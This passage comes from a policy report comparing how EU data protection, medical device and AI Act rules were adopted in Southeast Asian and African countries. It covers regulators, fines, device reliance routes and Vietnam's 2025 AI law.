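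A data protection act and someone to enforce it also bring a country a smaller benefit that doesn't depend on a Commission decision. They make it easier for a European company to check the country's law before signing the clauses. The most likely explanation is that most governments wanted a privacy law for their own reasons, and that the transfer rules made the European one the obvious model.

### Six laws and what they changed

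The table lists the six laws by the year in which parliament passed them, with Singapore's for comparison.

| Country | Law passed | Main duties apply from | Regulator | Highest administrative fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2012 | July 2014 | Since 2013 | S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher |
| South Africa | 2013 | July 2021 | Since December 2016 | 10 million rand |
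| Kenya | 2019 | November 2019 | Since November 2020 | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower |
| Thailand | 2019 | June 2022 | Since 2022 | 5 million baht per violation |
| Indonesia | 2022 | October 2024 | Still planned in July 2026 | 2% of annual revenue |
| Nigeria | 2023, after a 2019 regulation | June 2023 | Since 2022 | 10 million naira or 2% of revenue, whichever is higher |
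| Vietnam | 2025, after a 2023 decree | January 2026 | Ministry of Public Security | 5% of annual revenue, for illegal transfers abroad |

All six took the basic European structure, in which a company needs a legal ground to use someone's data, people have rights over their data, and the company that decides how to use the data answers for contractors that process it. South Africa worked mainly from the 1995 directive, since the GDPR did not exist yet. Kenya's data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, said the country's Data Protection Act "largely mirrors the GDPR" (Privacy Laws & Business, *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*).

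South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia also adopted versions of the GDPR's limits on important decisions that software makes alone. If a lending app in Nairobi automatically rejects a borrower, the borrower can ask the lender to reconsider. So some European protection against AI reached these countries through their privacy laws before any of them had an AI law.

The biggest change was to the penalties. The EU caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. Kenya changed this to whichever is lower, so even its largest phone company can't be fined more than about $39,000 per infringement. Thailand's limit is about $150,000. Some countries added prison terms, which the GDPR does not contain. In Thailand, certain violations for unlawful gain can bring up to a year in prison, according to the law firm One Asia.

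States also exempted some of their own activities. Thailand's act does not cover parliament, the courts, or public bodies when they protect state security. Kenya exempts processing necessary for national security or the "public interest", which could be interpreted broadly. The GDPR also excludes national security, so the difference is partly one of degree.

Data localisation rules, which keep data inside the country, did not come from the GDPR. The GDPR restricts transfers but does not require any company to keep its data in Europe. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law makes Vietnamese companies store certain user data in the country, and foreign companies may have to do the same if the ministry demands it. Kenya lets a minister order that some kinds of data stay on Kenyan servers.

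### Regulators and fines

The GDPR depends on regulators that can act against their own governments. Vietnam made the Ministry of Public Security its data protection regulator. The ministry also runs the police, so someone who objects to how the police use their data must complain to the same ministry. Kassait has stressed that a country needs an independent authority to win an EU adequacy decision. Vietnam would fail that condition even if the rest of its law closely matched the GDPR.

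Indonesia's data protection law imposes duties, but the regulator it calls for does not yet exist. The law gave the government two years to set one up, and the deadline passed in October 2024 without even a presidential regulation to create it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt moving at snail's pace in forming data protection body* (2024). The law's general implementing regulation is dated 16 July 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *PDP Law Updates* reports that lawyers were circulating copies before the government had officially published it.

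That month a deputy minister said the presidential regulation was nearly ready, and PPC Land's *Indonesia's data law faces court test* (2026) puts it about two months away, though the law itself was under review at the Constitutional Court. The planned body would work independently but report to the president through the communications ministry, according to RRI's *Indonesia Finalizes AI Roadmap and Data Protection Regulation* (2026). Until it exists, a directorate in that ministry oversees the law. No administrative fines are known to have been issued under the law.

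The other four countries have each issued at least one fine, though it took a while. The first fine came ten years after the law passed in South Africa, five years after in Thailand and three years after in Kenya.

- **South Africa** fined its own justice department 5 million rand in 2023, after a ransomware attack exposed weak security.
- **Kenya** began in December 2022 with the phone maker Oppo, which paid the maximum. In 2023 it fined a digital lender that had used people's contact details to send threatening messages, and a school that had posted pupils' pictures without their parents' consent.
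- **Nigeria** has gone furthest. It fined Fidelity Bank 555.8 million naira (about $350,000) in 2024 and Meta $32.8 million in 2025. Meta went to court, and the two sides settled.
- **Thailand** fined an e-commerce company 7 million baht in 2024 and announced five more cases in 2025, one of them against a state agency, according to DLA Piper's *Thailand PDPA Crackdown 2025* (2025).

Thailand's enforcement record looks stronger in its privacy regulator's announcements than in its total fines. MLex's *Thai privacy regulator steps up enforcement with fines in five cases* (2025) reported that the regulator had issued nine fines worth more than 21.5 million baht ($654,000) by August 2025. The regulator's fourth-anniversary press release, published on the Thai news site RYT9 in June 2026, gave the same total, so either it had issued no fines for ten months or the release reused an old figure.

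Thailand's data protection law has also had effects other than fines. In November 2026, PostToday's *สคส. จี้การบินไทยสอบเหตุเข้าถึงข้อมูลจองตั๋ว 65,029 ราย* (2026) reported that Thai Airways had notified the regulator of unauthorised access to 65,029 passengers' bookings, and that the regulator was pressing the airline to find the cause. Before the law, the airline could probably have kept the incident from the regulator and the public.

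South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Thailand have therefore reached enforcement on the four-level test, while Indonesia has not moved beyond duties. Vietnam is harder to place. It has duties and a powerful supervisor, and its police have broken up rings that sold personal data, but there is little public record of action against ordinary companies, let alone the state.

#### Singapore's own way

Singapore wrote its Personal Data Protection Act before the GDPR and built it around consent and what a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Act does not cover government agencies, which follow separate rules. Later amendments brought it somewhat closer to the GDPR, for example by requiring companies to report serious data breaches.

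To govern data transfers, Singapore joined the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum's Cross-Border Privacy Rules, under which companies are certified against a common set of privacy principles. It also supports ASEAN's model contract clauses. Singapore has no EU adequacy decision, but its companies can receive European data under the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, as companies in other countries without one can. It has still become the region's main centre for data services.

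Singapore arguably has the most dependable data protection enforcement in Southeast Asia, although its law is the least European in the region. In 2019 its regulator imposed fines totalling S$1 million after hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, a public hospital group.

### The Malabo Convention

The African Union tried to spread data protection by treaty, adopting the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. The convention needed fifteen ratifications and entered into force only in June 2023, after Mauritania supplied the fifteenth. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, which have three of the continent's most active regulators, were not among the fifteen.

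Countries that ratify the Malabo Convention must pass a data protection law and set up an independent authority, but the convention has no court or agency that can force them to. Its data protection chapter borrows heavily from European law. Bhatti criticises Kenya for copying the GDPR when African rules such as the convention were available. But when Kenya passed its law in 2019, the convention was four years from entering into force, and copying it would have given Kenya much of the same European content in an older version.

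### Whether the laws were worth having

Bhatti's report, published by the Center for Data Innovation in January 2026, is the fullest attack on GDPR-style laws in poorer countries. It calls them the product of "regulatory imperialism" and argues that they raise costs, divert scarce staff and favour Western companies that already comply. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors of more than $10,000 include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, according to ITIF's *Our Supporters*. The report's evidence is uneven, and there is reason to check it because several of these companies have paid large GDPR fines, or could.

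The report cites one of ITIF's own studies, which found that tighter limits on data flows cut South Africa's gross output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. These figures cannot measure the effect of GDPR-style laws, because the main duties of South Africa's law were not in force until 2020 and Indonesia had no such law until 2022. Most of the report's other cost figures, such as an 8.1% fall in profits, come from companies in Europe.

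As demand for privacy software grew in Brazil, the number of Western suppliers rose from none to 17, compared with four domestic ones. Much of the business created by Brazil's data protection law therefore went abroad. Something similar could happen with AI compliance tools in Nigeria or Indonesia.

The report's best evidence is on how weak some regulators are. Kenya's data protection office reported that it lacked 76% of the resources it needed. In 2022, Cape Verde's office issued more than 1,300 authorisations for data transfers and no fines, so it mostly grants permits.

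African scholars with no stake in the transatlantic dispute have found the same weakness. Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, who study technology law, write in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that many countries have passed data protection laws without setting up a regulator, or have a regulator that cannot afford to enforce them. They suspect that one cause is the habit of copying European texts without asking what local people need. Bhatti wants countries to reject EU-style AI rules and build looser regional schemes, but Yilma and Mutung'u think Africa needs AI legislation, as long as it starts from how companies and governments there use AI.

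Defenders of the laws stress trade and trust. When the EU and Brazil recognised each other's data protection as adequate, Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, said the deal showed that "strong privacy protections can coexist with innovation and growth", according to European Interest's *The EU and Brazil agree to create the biggest area*. Kassait has predicted "immense economic benefits" from adequacy for Kenya, according to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Kenya Set to Gain Economically from EU Adequacy Decision* (2024). Both were promoting their own work, but Bhatti cites a study that supports them, which found that digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries with adequacy. Bhatti uses it to show what excluded countries lose, but it is equally an argument for aligning with the EU if the Commission will grant adequacy.

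Bhatti complained in a report published on 26 January 2026 that Brazil, India, Kenya and South Africa had copied the GDPR without being rewarded with EU adequacy decisions. The complaint quickly became outdated, because the European Commission adopted its decision on Brazil the same day and by November Kenya was close to receiving one.

The cases are a better defence of these laws. The threatened Kenyans could complain to a regulator, and the lender paid. Meta had to negotiate with a Nigerian authority over Nigerians' data. These gains are modest for laws that cover hundreds of millions of people, and nobody seems to have measured whether people's data is safer overall. But a country without a law, or with a law and no regulator, would not have had them.

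### Why the AI Act is harder to export

The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions. If the Philippines passed a word-for-word copy of the Act, the Manila firm with the CV screener would still have to complete the whole European procedure before selling in Munich. An agreement on foreign testing bodies would not help either, because the firm assesses its screener itself. Kenya's ministers could tell parliament that a data protection law might bring call-centre jobs, but they cannot make a similar case for an AI law.

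The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions, which let personal data flow freely from the EU to approved countries. How much this matters depends on why countries copied the GDPR. If most wanted a privacy law anyway, adequacy was only a secondary motive, and governments worried about deepfakes or biased lending may still use the EU's AI law as a model. But they won't have the same reason to stay close to it. Kenya spent two years on talks that began with a search for gaps in its data protection rules, because an adequacy decision depended on them. A country that copies the AI Act can drop any part it finds inconvenient without losing anything in Europe.

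Much of the AI Act also takes more technical capacity to enforce than data protection law does. Data protection rests on principles, many of which a small office with a lawyer can apply when it receives a complaint. Kenya's regulator fined the school on the basis of the pictures and the lack of consent. To show that a CV screener is too inaccurate, a regulator needs test data, engineers, the provider's logs and an agreed measure of accuracy, which the AI Act leaves to technical standards. But many of the Thai fines were for poor security, which is a technical matter, and some of the AI Act's rules are as simple as privacy rules. A small office could enforce the duty to label deepfakes and most of the bans far more easily than the high-risk requirements.

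The GDPR began to apply on schedule, two years after its adoption, and built on more than twenty years of practice under the earlier data protection directive. In January 2019 the French regulator fined Google €50 million under it. When Kenya and Thailand passed their laws that year, they were copying rules that companies already followed and regulators already enforced. Even with a working model to copy, Thailand postponed its law twice.

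By contrast, a parliament that copies the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules before December 2027 will impose duties on its own companies that no European company yet has to meet, and it will have no European cases to consult. A cautious ministry in Accra or Kuala Lumpur has good reason to wait until the rules apply in Europe and there are cases to study.

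## How medical device rules were harmonised in ASEAN and Africa

Medical devices are a closer precedent for the AI Act than data protection, because the EU modelled the Act on the product safety laws it already used for scanners and heart valves. Countries in Southeast Asia and Africa have also spent years harmonising their device rules, so there is a record of what they adopted from the EU and how long it took.

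### How regulators control a device

Suppose a company in Rotterdam makes software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The company first has to state the software's intended purpose, which decides whether it is a medical device. A chatbot sold for diagnosing coughs is a medical device, but a general chatbot normally isn't, even if people ask it about their cough.

A device's purpose also determines its risk class. The usual international scheme has four classes, from A (a tongue depressor) through B (a hypodermic needle) and C (a ventilator) to D (a heart valve). Software that guides a diagnosis tends to be in class C or D, because a wrong answer can delay treatment for months.

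The company then puts together a technical file with the design, the risks it has found, its test results and the clinical evidence. For all but the lowest class, an outsider normally checks the file. In the EU the checker is a notified body, and in Singapore it is the regulator. If the device passes, most countries outside the EU require the company to register it before selling it.

The company's duties continue after the sale. If the software misses a case and a patient is harmed, the company must report the incident and may have to fix or recall the product. Under ASEAN's rules, a software update meant to reduce a serious risk to patients is a corrective action that the company must report, even if the update is sent over the internet.

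The AI Act requires much the same of providers of high-risk AI systems. The biggest difference is that most AI providers can skip the outside check.

### The task force behind the ASEAN rules

In September 1992, officials and industry representatives from the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan met in Nice to discuss making their device rules more alike. This led to the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), which first met in January 1993. Australia joined that November. The task force started slowly, according to *GHTF History*, the official history kept by its successor, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). By 1998 the study groups had several documents ready, including one on essential safety principles, but the task force could not distribute them because it had never agreed how to approve a document. It accepted a set of procedures in September 2000.

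No country in Southeast Asia or Africa was a founding member of the task force. Singapore came closest, because it co-hosted the 2002 conference and a training seminar for regulators from developing systems. A working group under ASEAN's standards committee later turned the task force's model into regional rules. It had drafted a guide to the common technical file by October 2010 (ASEAN, *Guidance to Common Submission Dossier Template*, 2010). ASEAN's economic ministers signed the Agreement on Medical Device Directive in Bangkok on 21 November 2014, twenty-two years after the meeting in Nice.

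Much of the content comes from Europe. The European Commission's representatives proposed the task force's working framework, and Europe held the chair until February 1998. Like EU product law, the ASEAN directive sets essential principles, lets firms show that they meet them by following recognised technical standards, and requires the manufacturer to sign a declaration of conformity.

But ASEAN took this content from a forum in which the EU was one of five members, and American and Japanese officials had also worked on it. A Thai minister could adopt it without choosing between the EU and the US. That probably made the decision easier, although nobody can say whether ASEAN would have copied a directive that came from the EU alone.

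In 2017 the EU replaced its device laws with stricter regulations, and ASEAN does not seem to have followed. For medical devices, ASEAN's *Agreements and Declarations* still lists only the 2014 directive, its eight annexes and some interpretative notes. Thailand's classification notice, issued in 2015 to conform to the directive, has 16 rules for devices other than laboratory tests, according to slides from Khon Kaen University. The EU's 2017 regulation has 22, including a new one that moved most diagnostic software into a higher class. Every ASEAN member must agree in writing to change the directive's main text, but a committee of national regulators can revise the annexes.

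In one area the EU moved towards the task force's approach instead. Its 2017 law on laboratory tests replaced an older system of lists with classes A to D.

### What ASEAN members share

The directive formally entered into force on 1 January 2015, but only among members that had ratified or accepted it, and at that point none had. ASEAN's treaty register, ASEAN (2014), gives these dates:

| Year | Members that ratified or accepted |
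|---|---|
| 2015 | Singapore, Laos |
| 2016 | Vietnam |
| 2018 | Myanmar, Indonesia |
| 2019 | Cambodia |
| 2020 | Malaysia |
| 2021 | Thailand, the Philippines |

The register has no entry for Brunei, which signed in 2014, or for Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN in 2025.

These dates only roughly show when practice changed. Thailand adopted the four classes almost six years before it ratified the directive. Vietnam accepted the directive in 2016, but its health ministry was still issuing criteria for judging the common file in January 2024.

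The text itself, published as ASEAN (2015), leaves a good deal to each country:

| Subject | Shared | National |
|---|---|---|
| Risk class | Four classes and the rules for assigning them | The final ruling in a dispute with a company |
| Technical file | One template | How much detail each approval route needs |
| Technical standards | A list recognised by the regulators' committee | Any other standards a regulator accepts |
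| Assessment | The requirements to check against | Who checks, and the decision |
| Registration | The duty to register | A separate registration in each country, with exemptions |
| Labels | Suggested content | The actual requirements and the language |
| After sale | Recording incidents and telling other members about action taken | Deadlines, recalls and penalties |

A member can also refuse a compliant device on religious or cultural grounds, and can ban refurbished devices.

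Countries applying the shared rules did not always put a device in the same class. Malaysia's regulator, the Medical Device Authority (MDA), publishes *Harmonised Classification of Medical Devices in ASEAN*, a list of particular devices whose class the members have agreed. The need for such a list suggests that members interpreted the rules differently. Regulators also change classes on their own. In June 2026 Singapore moved COVID-19 tests from Class D to Class C because the disease had become less dangerous to the public.

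The institutions differ more than the wording of the rules. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) evaluates devices itself. Malaysia has private bodies assess devices before it registers them, which is closer to the EU's system.

In September 2026, ASEAN's health ministers agreed in principle to phase in a single submission, with Malaysia as the entry point for technical files, according to Bernama's *ASEAN Eyes Single Submission Model For Medical Device Approval* (2026). Malaysia's health minister said a connected system would take time because some members were still working on their laws. Almost twelve years after the signing, the Rotterdam company still has to apply in each country separately.

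### African countries started later

Many African countries had no device rules to harmonise. *World Health Organization African Region national heads of units of diagnostics*, the proceedings of a WHO meeting, reports that 40% of countries in WHO's African Region had no regulations for medical devices, 32% had some, and there were no data for the other 28%. The region excludes most of North Africa, including Egypt.

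Countries without their own system for regulating medical devices often rely on European or American clearance. *Medical device regulation and oversight in African countries*, a review of 39 documents, found limited testing before sale, little monitoring afterwards, and too little money and expertise. By contrast, 20 of the 21 national regulators surveyed in *The domestication of the African Union model law on medical products regulation* had legislation on medicines. Fewer than half of the continent's regulators took part, and those that didn't may be weaker.

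The model law in that study's title is a template the African Union endorsed in 2016. It covers both medicines and devices, and governments can adopt it, adapt it or not use it.

The African Medicines Agency is the more ambitious project. A 2019 treaty created it, and it has operated from Kigali, Rwanda, since October 2025, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). By late October 2026, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty, and allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* urged the rest to do so. That month the agency inaugurated seven technical committees. The one for medical devices, diagnostics and emerging technologies would be the natural place to discuss AI.

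The agency does not approve products for the whole continent, because each country still makes its own decisions. Its head, Delese Mimi Darko, who used to run Ghana's food and drug regulator, wrote in *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (The New Times, 2026) that manufacturers spend time and money on separate procedures in every country, and that fixing this did not mean replacing national regulators.

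Regulators can still save time by sharing work. According to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026), the median time for a joint assessment of a medicine in the East African Community fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023. Ten African regulators have reached the third of WHO's four maturity levels, according to the same report. Those ratings have mostly covered medicines and vaccines, so they are weak evidence of whether a regulator could assess diagnostic software.

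In Africa, most of the shared technical work on devices has come from the African Medical Devices Forum (AMDF), a group of national regulators. It is mandated to write technical documents in line with international guidelines, according to AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency. The AMDF took its guidance for assessing files from IMDRF's standard table of contents, and its draft for auditing manufacturers from ISO. Africa has therefore used the same international forum as ASEAN, IMDRF, rather than taking its rules straight from EU law. The EU still advises and funds the new African Medicines Agency through the European Medicines Agency (EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*).

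African regulators first reviewed devices jointly in response to an emergency. In August 2025 they held their third joint session on mpox tests, according to Wairimu (2025), who chairs the forum. The forum planned to revise its continental procedure after that experience and try it out from 2026. It has also trained more than 120 African regulators (Boles, 2026). These steps are useful but fall far short of creating a continental market for scanners.

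### What a CE mark is worth abroad

Regulators in both regions use other regulators' assessments when making their own decisions, a practice called reliance, but some rely on them more than others.

Suppose the Rotterdam company already has a CE mark for its tuberculosis software and Singapore puts the software in Class C. HSA accepts approvals from five sources: EU notified bodies and the regulators of the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. A product with none of these approvals must go through a full evaluation. The table combines the conditions in HSA's *Registration overview of medical devices* with the prices in HSA's *Fees and turnaround time for medical devices*:

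| Route | Prior approvals | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | S$6,250, 220 working days | S$12,000, 310 working days |
| Abridged | At least one | S$3,900, 160 working days | S$6,250, 220 working days |
| Expedited | Two for Class D; stricter conditions than abridged for Class C | S$3,340, 120 working days | S$5,930, 180 working days |

The CE mark therefore saves the company S$2,350 and about three months. An American approval would save the same. HSA still evaluates the software, and either approval must cover the use the company intends in Singapore.

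Some foreign regulators now use Singapore's approvals in their own reviews. Since 1 March 2026, after a six-month trial, Malaysia has offered a shorter verification route for devices registered in Singapore, according to MDA (2026). Australia's regulator also accepts Singaporean approvals as evidence, alongside European and American ones (TGA (2026)).

In the other direction, Singapore lets devices registered in Malaysia use its abridged route, but only if Malaysia gave them a full assessment rather than a quick check.

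Malaysia and Thailand began a similar programme in 2026. It is small so far. In about the first ten weeks, Malaysia registered 15 devices through it, and Thailand had four applications under assessment (MDA, *Strengthening Regional Cooperation*, 2026).

#### South Africa

South Africa uses the CE mark differently. *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a notice to industry from the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA), requires AI devices in Classes C and D to have evidence of approval by the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia or Brazil, or proof of WHO prequalification. A company without a foreign approval waits longer in Singapore, but in South Africa it may be unable to enter the market at all.

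The CE mark is not enough by itself. SAHPRA can ask for more, for example to find out whether software trained on patients elsewhere works as well on South Africans. The company or its importer then gets a licence for its business, with its devices listed on the application, rather than approval for each product. South Africa published regulations for registering individual devices in December 2016, but SAHPRA had still not started registering them in September 2025.

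Under this policy, even a Cape Town start-up that makes the same tuberculosis software for South African clinics, with no plans to export, would first need a foreign approval or WHO prequalification. *The Evolving Landscape of Medical Device Regulation*, a survey of East, Central and Southern Africa, warns that clearance in Europe or the United States may cost too much for non-profit organisations and local developers, and that the procedures there were not designed around African needs.

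The rule still makes sense for a regulator with few software specialists, because the regulator gets a review by people who have seen many such products, at no cost to itself.

### AI inside medical devices

Notified bodies will start checking AI medical devices against the AI Act in August 2028. After that, a CE mark that a company shows to regulators in Pretoria or Singapore will also indicate compliance with the Act. This may be the most direct way for the Act's high-risk requirements to reach regulators in either region.

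Manufacturers can easily avoid this, though. Both regulators give the same treatment to a rival device with American clearance, which has never had to meet the AI Act. EU rules would come with a device only when its maker chose Europe as its reference market.

The two regions' AI-specific requirements for medical devices come mostly from outside the EU. In January 2025 IMDRF published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. According to FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice*, they build on principles that the American, Canadian and British regulators released in October 2021. The EU had a part in the final text as a member of IMDRF, but it did not write the first draft.

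Singapore has aligned its guidelines for software devices with these principles, according to HSA's *Medical Devices Industry Briefing* (2026). Applicants must describe the model, its inputs and outputs, and how the software fits into clinical work. They must also give the source, size and labelling of the training and test data. Their risk assessment must cover faults specific to machine learning, such as model drift, in which accuracy falls as patients or equipment change.

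A company can also get HSA to approve a plan for future updates and then make those changes without a new review each time. The American regulator's change control plans are similar, as is the AI Act's exception for changes that the provider specified at the first assessment.

In March 2026 Singapore also published new guidelines on AI in healthcare. They complement the device rules and cover both the hospitals that use AI and the companies that build it.

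South Africa's notice covers many of the same topics as the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight and monitoring in use. SAHPRA names the EU among the sources it drew on, but none of its nine references is an EU document. Seven come from IMDRF, WHO or the regulators and health ministries of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, and the other two are SAHPRA's own. On change control, SAHPRA describes the American approach and says it is waiting for IMDRF's guidance.

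In the notice, SAHPRA is most cautious about generative AI. A medical chatbot may give two users different answers to the same question, and its maker often can't tell the regulator what data the underlying model was trained on. SAHPRA has no separate procedure for such products and classifies them by the harm they could do. It invites companies that cannot meet a normal requirement to ask whether the best available information will be enough.

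Some other countries have barely started. Vietnam's health ministry, in *Quyết định 166/QĐ-BYT* (2024), asks applicants to mention new features in the device summary and gives nanotechnology and AI as examples.

In March 2026 IMDRF's management committee sent out a draft framework for a 90-day consultation, covering the whole life of an AI device, including its retirement. At the same meeting it admitted the South-East Asia Regulatory Network, whose membership only partly overlaps with ASEAN's (IMDRF's *29th MC Meeting Singapore March 2026 Outcome Statement* (2026)).

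The EU may not get its way in this forum. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that its unusually strict position could be a disadvantage when international standards are decided by majority. They also observed that stricter parties have tended to do well when negotiating mutual recognition agreements, but the EU has no such agreement on product testing with any country in Southeast Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

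### What this suggests for AI rules

General AI rules would take a long time to harmonise if they followed the same path. Device rules took 22 years to get from the first talks to ASEAN's signature, and nine members took about six more to ratify. Counting from 2017, when ISO and the IEC set up their AI committee, ASEAN ministers would sign an AI agreement in 2039 at the same pace. The comparison is crude, since governments are more worried about AI than they were about medical devices, and Vietnam passed its AI law without waiting for its neighbours. But a country that legislates alone gives up a shared file that its exporters can use elsewhere in the region.

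ASEAN members agreed to share mostly vocabulary and paperwork. They kept the power to decide whether a product may be sold, as have the members of the African Medicines Agency. An ASEAN agreement on AI would probably look similar, with common risk categories and a common documentation form, but each of the eleven members would still make its own decisions. On the four-level test, that would mean shared wording and some shared duties, while institutions and enforcement stayed national.

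Reliance is the part of the device system that could help a small regulator most, but it is also the hardest to transfer to the AI Act. It works because a notified body or a foreign regulator has examined the device. Singapore therefore closes its faster routes to devices that it puts in a higher class but a reference country puts in Class I, where the manufacturer typically just declares that its product complies.

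Most high-risk systems under the AI Act, including the Manila firm's CV screener, are in that position. If a regulator in Pretoria or Singapore treated AI the way it treats medical devices, it would give the screener's CE marking no weight.

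## What Southeast Asian governments have adopted

In July 2023 Reuters reported that the EU and its member states had sent officials to talks with at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, to argue for binding AI rules like those in the EU's draft AI Act. The response was lukewarm. Several governments wanted to see how the technology developed first, and some officials worried that early rules would hold back innovation. That October, Reuters reported that ASEAN was preparing a voluntary guide instead and had sent a draft to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment.

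### ASEAN's voluntary guides

ASEAN's digital ministers approved the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, six months before the AI Act entered into force. It lists seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, with advice for companies on applying them. Much of the advice follows Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which the country's digital and data protection agencies jointly produced, according to FULCRUM's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia*.

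A company that follows the guide estimates how likely its system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. It then decides whether a person should approve every decision, supervise and step in when needed, or leave the system to run alone. An employer in Manila that uses AI to screen CVs would probably choose one of the first two options, but no authority checks its choice.

ASEAN's guide bans no practices, lists no high-risk uses and sets no penalties. LSE's *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation* (2024) interprets this as ASEAN declining to side with any global power.

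ASEAN then published an expanded guide on generative AI in January 2025 and adopted a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030 that March. An ASEAN AI Safety Network was announced at a summit in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia and WEF Drive ASEAN's Next Leap in AI Governance* (2025). None of these creates a legal duty for any company. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) attributes this to ASEAN's norms of consensus and non-interference, and argues for a binding agreement. In January 2024, the speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives promised that the country would propose a regional legal framework when it chaired ASEAN in 2026, but no binding framework is known to have followed.

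The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* describes ASEAN's voluntary approach as a possible stopgap that gives members time to build capacity, but warns that they may drift towards EU, American or Chinese models in the meantime. Vietnam, the first member to pass a comprehensive AI law, is the best place to look for this drift.

### How Vietnam's draft changed

Vietnam's government told its Ministry of Science and Technology to write an AI law in late August 2025, and the ministry published a draft about a month later. *Vietnam's draft AI law*, a note by lawyers in Baker McKenzie's Vietnamese alliance, shows how close the draft was to the EU's AI Act. The draft had four risk levels, the highest of which was prohibited, and it set duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for models with systemic risk. Large companies could face fines based on their worldwide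 revenue, and a new National AI Commission would help enforce the law.

The minister was still proposing to ban "unacceptable-risk" systems on 17 November, according to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*. The law that Vietnam's National Assembly passed on 10 December no longer included the fourth tier, the rules for general-purpose models, the revenue-based fines or the commission.

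This history is strong evidence that the drafters were working from the AI Act, because special duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk" are a distinctively European idea, while many governments might think of sorting AI by risk. The drafters removed several of the most European parts in less than three months. The government's reasons are unknown, though doubts about enforcement and a wish to attract investment seem likely.

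### The two laws compared

Vietnam's AI law, No. 134/2025/QH15, took effect on 1 March 2026. Decree 142 added details in May, and Decision 33, the prime minister's list of high-risk systems, followed in August.

| Subject | AI Act | Vietnam's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Four, including banned practices | High, medium and low, with a separate list of prohibited acts |
| General-purpose models | Own set of duties | No duties |
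| Notifying the authorities | High-risk systems | High-risk and medium-risk systems |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Left to a later decree |
| Compensation for harm | Not covered | Deployer pays for harm from high-risk systems |
| Main supervisor | National authorities and the AI Office | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| High-risk duties start to bind | 2 December 2027 | Early 2027 |

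**Definitions.** Vietnam's AI law and the EU AI Act define an AI system in almost the same way, including the outputs they list: "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". This doesn't prove that Vietnam copied the EU, because the EU adapted its definition from one by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The definitions of provider and deployer are better evidence, because both closely follow the AI Act. In VGP's translation, a provider puts a system into circulation under its own name or trademark "regardless of whether that system has been developed by themselves", and the definition of a deployer excludes personal use. Vietnam adds a separate role for developers, who design or train a system but need not sell it. Developers have few duties beyond dealing with incidents.

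Vietnam's medium-risk tier covers much of what the EU's transparency duties cover, including chatbots and generated images. But Vietnam is stricter with an ordinary customer service chatbot. The EU does not require the chatbot's provider to notify any authority, while Vietnam requires the provider to write a classification dossier and notify the ministry before launch. Decree 142 softens this requirement by excluding certain internal systems, office tools, and AI in games and films, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. The decree classifies AI systems, and covers a model only when it is part of one (Index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*).

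**Bans.** The EU and Vietnamese laws both prohibit some forms of manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Vietnam did not adopt the other bans that applied in the EU at the time, including those on social scoring, crime prediction from personality profiles, and live facial recognition by police. Several of these restrict the state rather than companies. Vietnam's law does prohibit false content that could seriously harm national security or public order, a ban that protects the state. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie, comparing the two laws, describe the prohibitions as intentionally broad and say they give local authorities extensive powers. Vietnam adopted about two of the EU's bans, although the political scientist Ben Crum had expected them to be the easiest part of the Act for other parliaments to borrow.

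**Provider duties.** The duties of high-risk providers fall under much the same headings as the EU's but are looser. Providers must ensure good-quality data only "within technical capacity". Article 14 does not require a quality management system and has no separate requirement for accuracy or robustness. A conformity assessment checks a system against Article 14, so a provider might pass it without showing how often its system is wrong.

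On paper, Vietnam requires more of its public bodies. An agency must write and publish an impact assessment if it runs a system that is high-risk or significantly affects human rights, though it does not have to publish state secrets, business secrets or personal data.

**Penalties and compensation.** The law sets no fines, and Baker McKenzie says the government must issue a separate decree before it can impose any. Index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND* reports that the ministry has been drafting a decree on penalties in the digital technology industry, with a maximum of 200 million dong (roughly €6,500) for organisations. If the same limit applied to AI, a fine would do little to deter a large company, and the ministry's power to have a system suspended or recalled after a serious incident would matter far more.

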